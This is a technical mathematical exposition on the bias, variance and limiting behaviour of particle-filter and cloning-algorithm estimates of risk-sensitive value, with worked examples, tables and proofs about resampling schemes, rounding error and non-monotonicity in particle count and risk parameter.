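It also excludes some ordinary processes. Whiteley and Kantas (2012), in *Calculating principal eigen-functions of non-negative integral kernels*, point out that their one-step version rules out any process on a continuous space that has a fixed chance of staying exactly where it is. They expect similar error bounds to be very hard to prove under much weaker assumptions.

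### When the horizon and the number of particles grow together

The linear bound suggests increasing K in proportion to n, which keeps the error in the total value bounded but does not make it vanish. Bérard and colleagues found the limiting distribution of this error, which Pitt and colleagues had conjectured from simulations.

**Theorem.** Let n and K grow so that n/K tends to a positive number α. Under the conditions below, log(Ẑ_K/E[Ẑ_K]) converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean −ασ²/2 and variance ασ².

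Here σ² is the variance per step, defined as the limit of the sum of the variances of the normalised future weights, divided by n. The same sum appears in the fixed-horizon central limit theorem. The long-horizon theorem requires the limit to exist and be positive, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight at each step to stay below a fixed bound, and the process, reweighted by its future rewards, to forget its starting point exponentially fast. These conditions are enough with multinomial resampling.

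The mean and the variance are linked because Ẑ_K is unbiased. If the logarithm of a variable is normal with mean μ and variance s², the variable has mean exp(μ + s²/2). The ratio Ẑ_K/E[Ẑ_K] has mean 1 for every n and K, so μ = −s²/2. In the proof, the first-order errors at each step produce the normal distribution, and the second-order errors add up to an almost deterministic bias.

In units of reward, the limiting distribution of the error has mean −ασ²/(2β) and standard deviation σ√α/|β|. Convergence in distribution rules out a vanishing bias, though it does not by itself determine the limit of the particle value. The function x − 1 − log x is nonnegative, and its expectation at x = Ẑ_K/E[Ẑ_K] equals the size of the bias in log Ẑ_K. By Fatou's lemma, the limit of this expectation is at least its value under the limiting distribution, ασ²/2.

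The table shows the example with a coin flip at every step, using as many particles as steps, so α = 1 and σ² = 0.580.

| Steps and particles | Relative variance, particles | Relative variance, independent rollouts | Bias of the particle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.757 | 9.6 | −0.319 |
| 100 | 0.783 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | −0.293 |
| 1,000 | 0.786 | 5 × 10¹⁹⁵ | −0.290 |

The bias settles at −0.290, which matches the theorem. It vanishes only if the number of particles K grows faster than the horizon n. Even keeping it constant requires doubling the number of particles when the horizon doubles, which quadruples the number of simulated steps.

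### Value per step on an infinite horizon

For a process that runs indefinitely without discounting, the total value usually grows without limit, so we divide it by the number of steps. The limit is the logarithm of an eigenvalue. Define a matrix Q whose entry Q(x, y) is exp(βr(x)) times the probability of moving from x to y, where x and y are state-action pairs. The multiplicative Bellman equation multiplies by this matrix once for every step. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, if strong mixing holds, Q has a positive eigenvalue λ that is larger in size than all the others, and for large n

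E[exp(βG)] ≈ λⁿ h(x),

where x is the starting pair and h is the corresponding eigenvector, suitably scaled. The value per step therefore tends to (log λ)/β. The starting pair adds only (log h(x))/β to the total value, and its share per step vanishes. Whiteley and Kantas prove the corresponding result for general state spaces and show that the approximation improves exponentially fast with n.

For example, suppose a process has two states, with rewards of 0 and 1 per step, and switches between them with probability 0.1 after each step. At β = 1, the rows of Q are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1e, 0.9e), and the larger eigenvalue is 2.464. The value per step is 0.902, compared with a mean reward of 0.5. Starting in the better state raises the total value by 2.75, however long the process runs.

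A fixed number K of independent rollouts cannot estimate this value on a long enough horizon. For positive β, their estimate lies between the average and the highest return in the sample. As the horizon n grows, every return divided by n converges to 0.5, so the estimate per step also converges to 0.5, a limit that contains no information about risk.

The particle estimate per step also has a much smaller bias that remains however long the run. The K particles together form a Markov chain, so the average of log Z_t converges to its expectation under that chain's long-run distribution. This expectation is about log λ − σ²/(2K), where σ² is again the variance per step, 0.149 in the example. We computed the actual biases below from the long-run distribution of the number of particles in each state.

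| Particles K | Predicted bias per step | Actual bias per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.074 | −0.402 |
| 2 | −0.037 | −0.151 |
| 10 | −0.0074 | −0.009 |

The standard deviation of the per-step estimate is about σ/(|β|√(nK)). A longer run therefore reduces the random error but not the bias, just like averaging many small runs. The leading bias exceeds the standard deviation when n is larger than 4K/σ², which is about 270 steps with ten particles.

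### Evidence from cloning algorithms

Physicists use nearly the same method to study rare behaviour in systems such as glasses and models of particle transport. They call the particles clones and the method a cloning algorithm. Giardinà, Kurchan and Peliti introduced the standard version in 2006. It estimates ψ(s), the long-run growth rate of E[exp(−s × total)], where the total might be the number of times the system changes configuration. With s = −β, ψ(s) is β times the value per unit of time.

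The algorithm was widely used before anyone had analysed its convergence in detail. Nemoto, Guevara Hidalgo and Lecomte (2016), in *Finite-time and finite-size scalings in the evaluation of large-deviation functions*, described the population as a birth–death process that tracks how many clones are in each state. From this they derived a systematic error of order 1/K that remains after an infinitely long run, and a variance between runs of order 1/(τK) for a run of length τ. They worked out both errors for a system with two states. Unlike a standard particle filter, their algorithm removes or copies a random clone after each selection to keep the population constant. This makes the expected number of copies only approximately proportional to the weight, so the constant in its bias may differ from a particle filter's.

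They also considered averaging the exponential-scale estimates over many runs before taking the logarithm. They warn that this needs a very large number of repetitions when the runs are long, which the theory above explains. At a fixed K, the relative variance of Ẑ_K grows roughly like exp(σ²n/K), so the number of runs needed grows at about the same rate.

A companion paper, *Finite-Time and -Size Scalings in the Evaluation of Large Deviation Functions* (Guevara Hidalgo, Nemoto and Lecomte, 2016), tested the scalings on a different version of the algorithm, in which clones change state at random times. The first example was a single site that switches between empty and occupied, with the switches counted. The estimates were averages over 10,000 runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 clones at s = −0.2, where the exact value is 0.472 switches per unit of time, compared with a mean of 0.42. With ten clones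 the estimate was far from the exact value even after a long run, and it improved with more clones. For each number of clones, the estimate approached its own long-run limit with an error proportional to 1/t, where t is the length of the run.

Their second test was a contact process, a simple model of infection on a ring of sites. Infected sites recover at rate 1, and healthy ones become infected at a rate that increases with the number of infected neighbours. With six sites and between 20 and 200 clones, the errors were consistent with 1/t and 1/K scaling, and extrapolating to infinite t and K gave better estimates than the largest simulation alone.

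The scaling broke down on a larger ring. Guevara Hidalgo (2017), in *Breakdown of the Finite-Time and -Population Scalings of the Large Deviation Function*, repeated the experiment with 100 sites, again with 20 to 200 clones, and fitted the error to powers of t and K. At s = −0.1, which favours active histories, the error still shrank like 1/t and 1/K. At s = 0.2, which favours inactive ones, it shrank only like t^(−0.7) with time, and the fitted error grew with the number of clones, like K^0.16. He concluded that the estimate has no limit in this range and is no longer reliable.

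The second part of this conclusion is better supported than the first. A ring of 100 sites has finitely many configurations, and each can lead to every other, so the theory of particle filters suggests that the error should eventually shrink like 1/K. The fits cover only a tenfold range of small populations and were made near a dynamical phase transition, where very active and very inactive histories coexist and, as Guevara Hidalgo notes, existing methods perform poorly. Probably 200 clones are too few for the 1/K behaviour to appear. Even so, someone who extrapolated from these populations would still get a wrong answer.

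The size of the system matters because resampling over time does not stop the relative variance of the weights from growing exponentially with the number of components. Suppose a system has 100 independent sites, and the weight from each site has a relative variance of 0.1 per step. The weight of the whole system then has a relative variance of 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800, at a single step. The sites of a contact process interact, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why 200 clones can be enough for six sites and far too few for 100.

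In the most extreme cases, a single clone can replace the entire population. Guevara Hidalgo (2018) notes in *Cloning Algorithms* that this can happen when selection rates fluctuate strongly, making the constant-population method unusable in practice. The alternative is to let the population grow or shrink freely and measure its growth rate. But when the population is small, chance delays in the first few events shift the whole later growth curve. Guevara Hidalgo reduces the resulting error by discarding the initial period and shifting the curves in time before averaging them.

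## The limit as the risk parameter goes to zero

As β goes to zero, the risk-sensitive value V_β tends to the expected return E[G]. If the rewards are bounded, the particle value V_β,K also tends to E[G] for every number of particles K, so its bias goes to zero. But the order of the limits can matter when the horizon is infinite or the return is heavy-tailed, and rounding can make the computed value wrong when β is tiny.

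With a single particle, the estimate is the return G, as shown earlier, so V_β,1 = E[G] at every β and its limit as β → 0 is also E[G].

### Convergence at a fixed number of particles

With more than one particle, β appears in the formula for the estimate and also sets the resampling probabilities, so the distribution of the particles changes with β.

**Theorem.** Suppose no reward exceeds M in absolute value. With multinomial resampling, V_β,K tends to E[G] as β → 0 for every fixed K and horizon n = T + 1.

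*Proof.* Let A_K be the particle-average return, which is the sum over time of the average reward of the K particles.

At each step, (1/β) log Z_t is the certainty equivalent of a reward picked at random from the K particles. These rewards lie in an interval of length L = 2M, so by the bound |β|L²/8 from the first section, the certainty equivalent differs from their average by at most |β|M²/2. Over n steps, the particle estimate therefore differs from A_K by at most n|β|M²/2 in every run.

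*The resampling.* Resampling picks particle j as a parent with probability w_t^j/(K Z_t), compared with 1/K under uniform selection. The ratio of these probabilities is w_t^j/Z_t. Both w_t^j and Z_t lie between exp(−|β|M) and exp(|β|M), so the ratio lies between exp(−2|β|M) and exp(2|β|M). A run contains KT such draws, and all its other probabilities are the same at every β. The likelihood ratio of a whole run therefore lies between exp(−2|β|MKT) and exp(2|β|MKT). Since A_K is at most nM in absolute value, its expectation differs from its expectation under uniform selection by at most

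nM (exp(2|β|MKT) − 1).

*The mean under uniform selection.* Uniform selection ignores the rewards, so the states and actions along a particle's ancestral path up to time t have the same distribution as an ordinary trajectory up to time t. The particle's expected reward at time t is therefore E[R_t], and summing over time gives E[A_K] = E[G].

Both error terms vanish as β → 0. ∎

The proof by Maddison and colleagues takes only a few lines. They note that the algorithm approaches one that resamples uniformly as β goes to zero, move the limit inside the expectation, and use the same fact about ancestries. Moving the limit inside needs justification because the expectation is taken over a distribution that also depends on β. In a finite Markov decision process the step is valid because the particle value is a finite sum over possible runs, and each run's probability and estimate vary continuously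 with β. The longer proof also covers infinitely many states and gives an explicit error bound.

### A bound that does not depend on the number of particles

The likelihood-ratio bound gets worse quickly as K grows. With ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, 100 particles and β = 0.001, it allows an error of about 50, although no return can exceed 10. Following the expected future rewards instead of the whole population gives a much tighter bound.

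Let q_t(s, a) be the expected total reward after time t, given state s and action a at time t. Consider the average rewards collected up to time t plus the average of q_t over the particles. Under uniform selection, the expected next value of this total equals its present value. When β is not zero, resampling changes it by

Σ_j (W_j − 1/K) q_t^j,

where W_j is particle j's share of the total weight and q_t^j is the value of q_t at particle j. This change is zero at β = 0. Its derivative with respect to β is the covariance between the present reward and the expected future reward, over particles weighted by W_j. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a standard deviation is at most half the range. The derivative is therefore at most M × (T − t)M, and the change is at most |β|M²(T − t).

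Summing over the T resampling steps gives |β|M²T(T + 1)/2. Adding the error from the formula, n|β|M²/2, gives

|V_β,K − E[G]| ≤ |β|n²M²/2.

In the example with ten steps, the bound is 0.05. The return lies in an interval of length 2nM, so this bound is the same as the general bound for V_β itself. The argument uses only the expected number of children of each particle, so it also applies to stratified, systematic and residual resampling.

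Because the bound is the same for every K, the order of the limits does not matter when rewards are bounded and the horizon is fixed. The result is E[G] whether we let K grow first, let β shrink first, or change both together.

### The slope at zero

As β moves away from zero, the particle value changes from E[G] more slowly than V_β does, and the two rates differ by half the variance of A_K.

**Theorem.** Under the same conditions, as β → 0,

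V_β,K = E[G] + (β/2)[Var(G) − Var(A_K)] + O(β²),

where Var(A_K) is the variance under uniform resampling.

*Proof.* Let X = log Ẑ_K, which is at most n|β|M in absolute value. Since Ẑ_K is unbiased, E[exp(X)] = E[exp(βG)]. Taking logarithms and expanding both sides in cumulants gives

E[X] + ½ Var(X) = βE[G] + ½ β² Var(G) + O(β³).

The first term on the left is βV_β,K. The proof of convergence showed that X/β is close to A_K, and that the distribution of the particles is close to the one under uniform resampling, so Var(X) = β² Var(A_K) + O(β³). Substituting and dividing by β gives the result. ∎

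The slope of V_β at β = 0 is ½ Var(G), so for β near zero the bias of the particle estimate is about −(β/2) Var(A_K). This is Zuckerman and Woolf's rule that the bias is proportional to the variance of the estimate, but here it holds at a fixed K as β goes to zero.

For independent rollouts, A_K is the average of K returns and has variance Var(G)/K, so the slope is ½(1 − 1/K) Var(G). This slope is zero for a single rollout and half the correct value for two.

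For particles, we can split the variance of A_K by time step:

Var(A_K) = (1/K) [Var(G) + Σ_t E(variance of q_t among the particles)],

where the sum runs over the T resampling steps and the inner variance is the average squared distance from the particles' own mean. The first term is the variance for independent rollouts. The second comes from choosing parents at random when some have better prospects than others. It is never negative, so the slope for particles with multinomial resampling is never larger than the slope for the same number of independent rollouts. It can even be below zero, as it is for two particles in the two-step example.

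### Resampling when all the weights are equal

At β = 0 all the weights are equal, so there is no reason to resample. If the filter resamples anyway, the estimate still has the right mean, E[G], but multinomial resampling adds the variance just described. On average, it leaves about 37% of the particles in a large population without children at every step, regardless of their rewards.

For example, suppose a fair coin flip at the start decides whether a trajectory earns 0 or 1 at every step. The average return of 100 independent rollouts has 1% of the variance of a single return. With uniform multinomial resampling, the estimate from 100 particles has 27% of the variance of a single return over 100 steps and 82% over 1,000 steps.

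This happens because the particles soon share a single ancestor. Under uniform multinomial resampling, two particles have the same parent with probability 1/K. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) calls this probability the pair merger rate and uses it to set the time scale of the ancestral tree. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) shows that, for multinomial resampling, the ancestry of a fixed number of particles converges to a standard random tree, Kingman's coalescent, as K grows. In this tree, the time for k lineages to become k − 1 is exponentially distributed with rate k(k − 1)/2. The mean times until a common ancestor sum to less than two units. With equal weights, one unit is K generations, so 100 particles typically share one ancestor after about 200 steps.

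This loss of diversity is harmless when the rewards at different steps are independent, as in the earlier example with a new coin flip at every step.

Systematic, stratified and residual resampling avoid the extra noise when the weights are exactly equal, because each gives every particle exactly one child. At a small but nonzero β, the weights are only nearly equal. Chopin, Singh and colleagues (2022) show in *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* that, for a fixed number of particles, the chance of every particle surviving does not tend to 1 under multinomial or residual resampling as the weights approach equality. Under residual resampling, a particle with slightly less than the average weight has an expected number of children just below one, which the scheme rounds down to zero. The particle's survival then depends on a random draw, even though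 it would be certain at β = 0.

For systematic resampling, Chopin and colleagues first sort the particles so that those with weights at or below the average come before the rest. In the notation used here, the probability that resampling changes the population at all is then approximately, for small positive β,

β × Σ_i max(R^i − R̄, 0),

where R̄ is the average reward of the particles. They also study killing resampling, in which each particle survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and otherwise a random draw in proportion to the weights replaces it. They prove that this scheme and the sorted version of stratified resampling change the population at least as often as sorted systematic resampling in the limit. The table applies their formulas to ten particles, five with a reward of 1 and five with a reward of 0, at β = 0.01.

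| Resampling scheme | Probability that the population changes |
|---|---|
| Systematic, sorted | 0.025 |
| Killing | 0.045 |
| Stratified, sorted | 0.125 |
| Multinomial | 0.9996 |

The experiments compared the resampling schemes on a random process that drifts back towards zero, with a weight that penalises time spent outside a narrow band. The time step was shortened from 1 to 1/4,096, which brings the weights closer to equality but increases the number of resampling steps. Each configuration had 10,000 runs, with up to 512 particles. At the longest time step, all schemes gave almost the same error in the normalising constant, the counterpart of E[exp(βG)]. As the step shrank, the errors of multinomial and residual resampling grew while the others remained stable. Sorted systematic resampling was among the two best schemes. As β → 0 at a fixed horizon, the number of resampling steps does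 not increase, so the noise from multinomial resampling stays bounded but does not vanish.

Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold also works, because the filter never resamples when |β| is small enough. Suppose the threshold is K/2 and the accumulated rewards of any two trajectories never differ by more than L. The log-weights then differ by at most |β|L, so the effective sample size is at least K/cosh²(|β|L/2), which is above K/2 whenever |β|L is below 1.76. For such β the filter is identical to independent rollouts, so the slope of its expected estimate at β = 0 is ½(1 − 1/K) Var(G).

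In the experiments by Chopin and colleagues, a threshold of half the particles made every scheme stable, including multinomial resampling. But multinomial resampling with a threshold still estimated the normalising constant less accurately than the best schemes that resample at every step. The best threshold was close to half the particles for multinomial resampling and close to all of them for sorted systematic resampling, which does little harm when the weights are nearly equal.

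### Heavy-tailed returns

If the return has a heavy upper tail, E[exp(βG)] can be infinite for every positive β even though the mean is finite. Suppose P(G > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. The mean is 1.5, but V_β is infinite for every β > 0. For negative β, V_β is finite and tends to 1.5 as β rises to zero, so V_β jumps from 1.5 to infinity as β passes zero.

The independent-rollout estimate with fixed K has no such jump. For positive β it lies between the average and the largest of the K returns, so its absolute value is at most the sum of their absolute values, which has a finite mean. As β → 0 the estimate tends to the average in every sample, so by dominated convergence its expectation tends to E[G].

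The order of the two limits now matters. Letting β go to zero first gives 1.5 for every K, but letting K grow first at any fixed positive β sends the estimate to infinity. At β = 0.001, the expected estimate from a thousand rollouts is about 1.5004, although the true value is infinite. At β = 1, the expected estimate from a million rollouts is between 121 and 136. These bounds hold because the estimate lies between the largest return minus (log K)/β and the largest return itself, and the largest of a million returns averages about 135.

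The particle value also tends to E[G] when rewards are unbounded but have finite means. No particle's share of the weight can exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio of a run relative to uniform selection is at most K^(KT). This bound does not depend on β, so dominated convergence applies.

### Long-run value with two closed classes

An infinite horizon can separate the limits even when rewards are bounded. Chávez-Rodríguez, Cavazos-Cadena and Cruz-Suárez (2015), in *Continuity of the optimal average cost in Markov decision chains*, give a simple example. The chain starts in a state with reward 0 and moves with equal probability to one of two states, where it stays forever. One pays 1 per step and the other pays −1. (They treat these as costs, but the calculation is the same.)

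The mean reward per step is 0. But over n steps the return is n − 1 or −(n − 1), so the risk-sensitive value per step is

(1/(βn)) log cosh(β(n − 1)).

As n → ∞, the value per step tends to 1 for every positive β and to −1 for every negative β. For positive β, the exponential of the better return grows so much faster than the other that its probability of one half lowers the total value by only (log 2)/β, which is zero per step in the limit. At β = 0.01, the value per step is 0.05 for 11 steps, 0.43 for 101 steps and 0.93 for 1,001 steps. The transition from near 0 to near 1 occurs when the horizon is roughly 1/β, so whether β is small depends on the horizon.

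Independent rollouts behave almost the same way. On a long horizon at positive β, their estimate per step is close to 1 unless all K rollouts enter the worse class, so its expectation tends to 1 − 2^(1−K). For ten rollouts, this limit is 0.998.

Particles with multinomial resampling do much worse at small β, because one class eventually takes over the population, partly by chance. If p is the share of particles in the better class, each resampling step raises the expected share by about 2βp(1 − p), but the randomness of resampling also multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by about 1 − 1/K. Adding up the increases gives a long-run value per step of about β(K − 1) when βK is small. With ten particles at β = 0.01, this is 0.09, far below the true value of 1. For any fixed K, the particle value per step tends to 0, the mean reward, if we let the horizon grow first and then let β shrink.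 The filter needs many more than 1/β particles to find the better class reliably.

Chávez-Rodríguez and colleagues show that, with bounded costs, the optimal long-run value is continuous at every nonzero risk parameter, so it can be discontinuous only at zero. They also give a condition that guarantees continuity at zero. For a fixed policy, the condition is that the expected time to reach one particular state is bounded over all starting states. The chain with two closed classes fails this condition because neither class leads to the other.

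If there are infinitely many states, a single closed class does not guarantee that the value per step tends to the long-run mean reward as β goes to zero. In their second example, the states are 0, 1, 2, ..., and every state except 0 gives reward 1. From state x the chain moves to x + 1 with probability x²/(x + 1)² and otherwise jumps to 0, where it stays. The expected time to reach 0 is at most 1 + x, so the long-run mean reward is 0. But the probability of surviving n steps is x²/(x + n)², which decays more slowly than any exponential, while the weight on survival grows like exp(βn). The value per step is therefore 1 for every positive β.

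In a finite chain, the probability of remaining in a temporary state decays exponentially, and a small β cannot offset that decay. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005) describe such a case in *A characterization of the optimal risk-sensitive average cost*. The chain starts in a state that pays 1, stays there with probability ρ at each step, and otherwise moves permanently to a state that pays 0. The value per step is 0 as long as exp(β)ρ ≤ 1, and 1 + (log ρ)/β above that. For ρ = 0.9 the threshold is β = 0.105, and at β = 0.2 the value is 0.47. The value therefore has the correct limit as β goes to zero, the mean reward of 0. Above the threshold, the temporary state affects the long-run value, although it never affects the long-run mean reward.

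In a finite chain that satisfies the earlier mixing condition, the value per step is the same from every starting state and is continuous at β = 0.

Continuity at zero also explains why quite different utility functions can give the same optimal long-run value. Chávez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite a result for finite models with positive costs and utilities U for which U″/U′ tends to a constant as wealth grows. If the optimal long-run value under exponential utility is continuous in the risk parameter at that constant, U gives the same value as exponential utility with that parameter. For power and logarithmic utilities the constant is 0, so the agent behaves like a risk-neutral one.

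### Rounding error near zero

Rounding makes the formula (1/β) log Z_t inaccurate when β is tiny, because exp(βR) is then so close to 1 that most of the information about R is lost. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) analyses the simplest case, log(exp(x)). If the computer evaluates the exponential with a relative error of u, the result is about x + u. Setting x = βR and dividing by β gives an error of about u/|β| in the reward.

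The unit roundoff u is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in the standard half-precision format. At β = 0.001, half precision can therefore give an error of about 0.5 per step. In double precision, a single particle with a reward of 1 gives the following results.

| β | Computed value of (1/β) log exp(β) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00000008 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.11 |
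| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 |

In the last row, exp(β) rounds to exactly 1, so the algorithm returns zero whatever the policy does.

Rounding limits how accurately the ordinary formula with a very small β can approximate the expected return. For a one-step reward with variance 1 and many particles, the risk term contributes an error of |β|/2 and rounding contributes up to about u/|β|. The sum is smallest at |β| = √(2u), where it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in double precision and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision, and it grows if |β| is reduced further.

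Subtracting the largest exponent prevents overflow but does not solve this problem. Blanchard and colleagues show that the shifted and unshifted formulas have similar accuracy. They also find that the logarithm of a sum of K exponentials is most sensitive to small relative changes in its inputs when every exponent is close to −log K, because the result is then close to zero. This is the case for the logarithm of an average of nearly equal weights. Applying a standard log-sum-exp routine and then subtracting log K therefore loses accuracy too.

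The remedy is to avoid storing numbers close to 1. Most numerical libraries provide expm1(x), which computes exp(x) − 1 accurately for small x, and log1p(z), which does the same for log(1 + z). We can then compute

(1/β) log Z_t = (1/β) log1p((1/K) Σ_i expm1(βR_t^i)).

For small β, the rounding error is now on the order of u times the average size of the rewards, without the factor 1/|β|. *Computation of expm1(x) = exp(x) − 1* describes such a function. In binary arithmetic, subtracting 1 from exp(x) loses digits when x is between about −0.69 and 0.41. In that range, the function sums the Taylor series x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ... until adding another term doesn't change the result.

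We can combine this formula with the earlier shift that prevents overflow. We subtract m from each R_t^i and add it back to the result, where m is the largest reward among the particles if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative. The same code then works for both small and large β.

At β = 0 itself the formula still divides by zero, so the code needs a separate branch that returns the average reward. Jonnalagadda and colleagues include such a risk-neutral branch in the definitions of their objective and algorithms. In a particle algorithm, the branch should also turn off multinomial resampling. Maddison and colleagues did this in their experiments, using K independent trajectories for the runs at β = 0.

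## Whether more particles or a larger risk parameter always raise the estimate

The risk-sensitive value V_β never decreases as β rises, and for positive β the particle value V_β,K approaches it from below as the number of particles K grows. Maddison and colleagues introduced the particle value but left open whether it also rises steadily with β and with K. The estimate from independent rollouts does rise steadily with both, but the two-step example shows that the particle value does not always rise with either.

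### Independent rollouts

For positive β, adding a rollout never lowers the expected estimate from independent rollouts. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved this for a training objective of the same form by averaging over subsets of the sample.

Take K + 1 independent rollouts with weights w_i = exp(βG^i), and let a_i be the average of the K weights that remain when we leave out rollout i. Each weight appears in K of these K + 1 averages, so the mean of the a_i is the average of all the weights. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

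log(average of all K + 1 weights) ≥ (1/(K + 1)) Σ_i log a_i.

Each a_i comes from K independent rollouts, so the right-hand side has the same expectation as the logarithm of the average over K rollouts. Dividing by β gives the result. For negative β, the division reverses the inequality, so the expected estimate never rises with K.

For example, suppose three rollouts at β = 1 have returns −2, −2 and 0. The logarithm of their average weight is −0.859. The three possible pairs give −2, −0.566 and −0.566, which average −1.044.

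For any fixed sample, raising β never lowers the estimate. The exponential of the estimate is the power mean of the numbers exp(G^i) with exponent β, and power means never decrease as the exponent rises. The proof is the one given earlier for V_β, applied to the K sampled returns instead of the distribution of G. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) proves both properties for a parameter α that corresponds to 1 − β here.

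They also point out a possible use. Since the estimate is too low on average but rises with β, a larger β can cancel the bias. In the two-step example, two independent rollouts at β ≈ 5.2 give −0.566 on average, which is exactly V_1. (We can only find this β because we already know V_1.)

### More particles can lower the value

Neither proof carries over to particles. If we delete one particle from a filter with K + 1 particles, the remaining K do not behave like a filter with K particles, because their parents were chosen using all K + 1 weights. The estimate is also a product of dependent averages rather than an average, as Sherlock, Thiery and Lee (2016) put it in *Pseudo-marginal Metropolis–Hastings using averages of unbiased estimators*.

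In the two-step example, where option A pays +1 and then −3 and option B pays 0 twice, let j be the number of particles that draw A at the start, and m the number that copy A after resampling. The particle value is then

V_β,K = (1/β) E[log((j e^β + K − j)/K) + log((m e^(−3β) + K − m)/K)],

where j is binomial with K trials and probability ½, and m is binomial with K trials and probability j e^β/(j e^β + K − j). For small K, anyone can check the following values for β = 1 with a calculator.

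| K | Particle value | Independent-rollout value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.118 | −0.783 |
| 3 | −1.024 | −0.700 |
| 4 | −0.941 | −0.660 |
| 10 | −0.720 | −0.598 |
| Limit | −0.566 | −0.566 |

Adding a second particle moves the particle value away from the target. With three particles, the particle value is still below the expected return of −1, which a single trajectory estimates without resampling.

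Maddison and colleagues remark in *Filtering Variational Objectives* that convergence is monotonic for the bound of Burda and colleagues but not in general. They give no example, but the table includes one. Le, Igl and colleagues (2017) write in *Auto-Encoding Sequential Monte Carlo* that a larger K should always give better performance at test time. This is false for particle filters if performance means the tightness of the bound.

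*Filtering Variational Objectives* reports test scores of −2.68, −2.77 and −2.58 for models trained on folk tunes with 4, 8 and 16 particles. The dip at 8 is not evidence that increasing the number of particles K can lower the estimate for a fixed model, because the scores come from three separately trained models, all evaluated with 128 particles.

The relative variance of Ẑ_K is not monotonic in K either. In the example, the earlier formula, 2.484/K − 1.904/K², gives 0.580, 0.766, 0.616 and 0.502 for one to four particles, so adding a second particle raises it. Sherlock and colleagues note that over many steps, adding particles to a small filter can instead greatly reduce the variance.

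### A larger risk parameter can lower the value

The same formula gives the particle value at other risk parameters.

| K | β → 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1.031 | −1.118 | −1.342 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.974 | −1.024 | −1.322 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.932 | −0.941 | −1.231 | −1.875 |
| Target V_β | −1 | −0.760 | −0.566 | −0.337 | 0 |

With two particles, the value starts to fall as soon as β leaves zero. The slope there is half the difference between Var(G), which is 1, and the variance of the particle-average return under uniform resampling. This variance is 17/16 for two particles and 5/6 for three, so the slopes are −1/32 and +1/12. With three or four particles the value therefore rises at first, but it has turned downwards by β = 2. (The two-particle value actually dips to about −1.551 near β = 5.6 before rising to its limit of −1.5.)

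At very large β, a single copy of A takes over the whole population, since its weight after one step is e^β times that of B. The estimate then tends to −2 unless all K particles draw B at the start. Its mean therefore tends to −2(1 − 2^(−K)), which falls with every added particle towards −2, the worst possible return. If K goes to infinity before β, the result is 0, the best possible return. The filter keeps several copies of B only if K is large compared with e^β, which is about 148 at β = 5.

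### Greedy resampling as the cause

If we hold all the particles' rewards fixed, each term (1/β) log Z_t rises with β, for the same reason as with independent rollouts. But β also changes which particles get copied, and so which rewards they collect later.

At β = 0 with two particles, the first effect contributes 11/32 to the slope and the second contributes −12/32. The second is the average covariance, among the particles, between the present reward and the expected future reward. This covariance is −3/4 for a single draw of the coin, and it is halved because two particles draw the same option half the time. With three particles the contributions are 7/12 and −6/12, so the slope is positive, at 1/12.

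If A's second reward were +3, the covariance would be positive and the two-particle slope would be 23/32. The estimate can fall when high early rewards are followed by low later ones, because resampling does not account for later rewards.

Le and colleagues identify the conditions a filter must meet to avoid this problem. With more than one particle, the bound is exact only if the filter's target distribution at each step already accounts for all later observations and the proposals match that distribution. In the example at β = 1, A would then have 12% of the weight after the first step instead of 73%.

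Some experimental evidence supports the same mechanism. In *Filtering Variational Objectives*, Maddison and colleagues conditioned their proposals on future observations. For models trained with independent samples, this improved the training-set bound on four of five datasets and left the fifth unchanged. For models trained with a particle filter, it improved the bound on three and worsened it on two. They attribute this difference to resampling, which treats every step as if it were the last. The particle-filter models still had the best bounds on all five datasets, so the harm from greedy resampling did not outweigh its benefits in these experiments.

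*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* provides a more direct case, using particle filters to search for a language model's solutions to mathematics problems while a second model scores the partial solutions. The early scores overstate the chance of a correct final answer, and the filter narrows to a few solutions too soon. Making the resampling probabilities more equal when diversity was low in the first half of the search raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 66% on 128 problems. The gain is only about eight problems, and the experiment measures correct answers, not the bias of an estimate.

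*Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an algorithm that builds strings symbol by symbol to match a target. The algorithm can check whether a partial string can still lead to a match, but not how probable a match is, so a particle that looks good early may have little weight later.

### Cases where the value does rise

If the reward at every step is drawn independently of the past, resampling does not change the estimate's distribution, and each (1/β) log Z_t is an independent-rollout estimate for a single step. The arguments above then apply to each step separately, so for positive β the particle value never falls as K or β rises.

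Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, base their analysis on a similar assumption, that the weights are independent across time and particles. They do not expect this to hold in practice, but they found that the tuning methods they derived from it still worked when it was badly violated.

Averaging Ẑ_K over more whole runs of the filter before taking the logarithm also never lowers the expected estimate at positive β. *Establishing some order amongst exact approximations of MCMCs* (2014) shows that averaging more unbiased estimates never increases the expectation of any convex function of the average, and −log is convex. The estimates need not be independent, as long as their joint distribution does not depend on their order.

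In the example at β = 1, combining two runs of two particles this way gives −0.851. A single run of two particles gives −1.118, and a single run of four gives −0.941. Four independent rollouts do even better, at −0.660.

### Comparing estimates across K and β

A common way to choose K is to increase it until the estimate stops improving. In the example, this rule would stop at K = 1 and give the expected return, whatever the risk parameter is.

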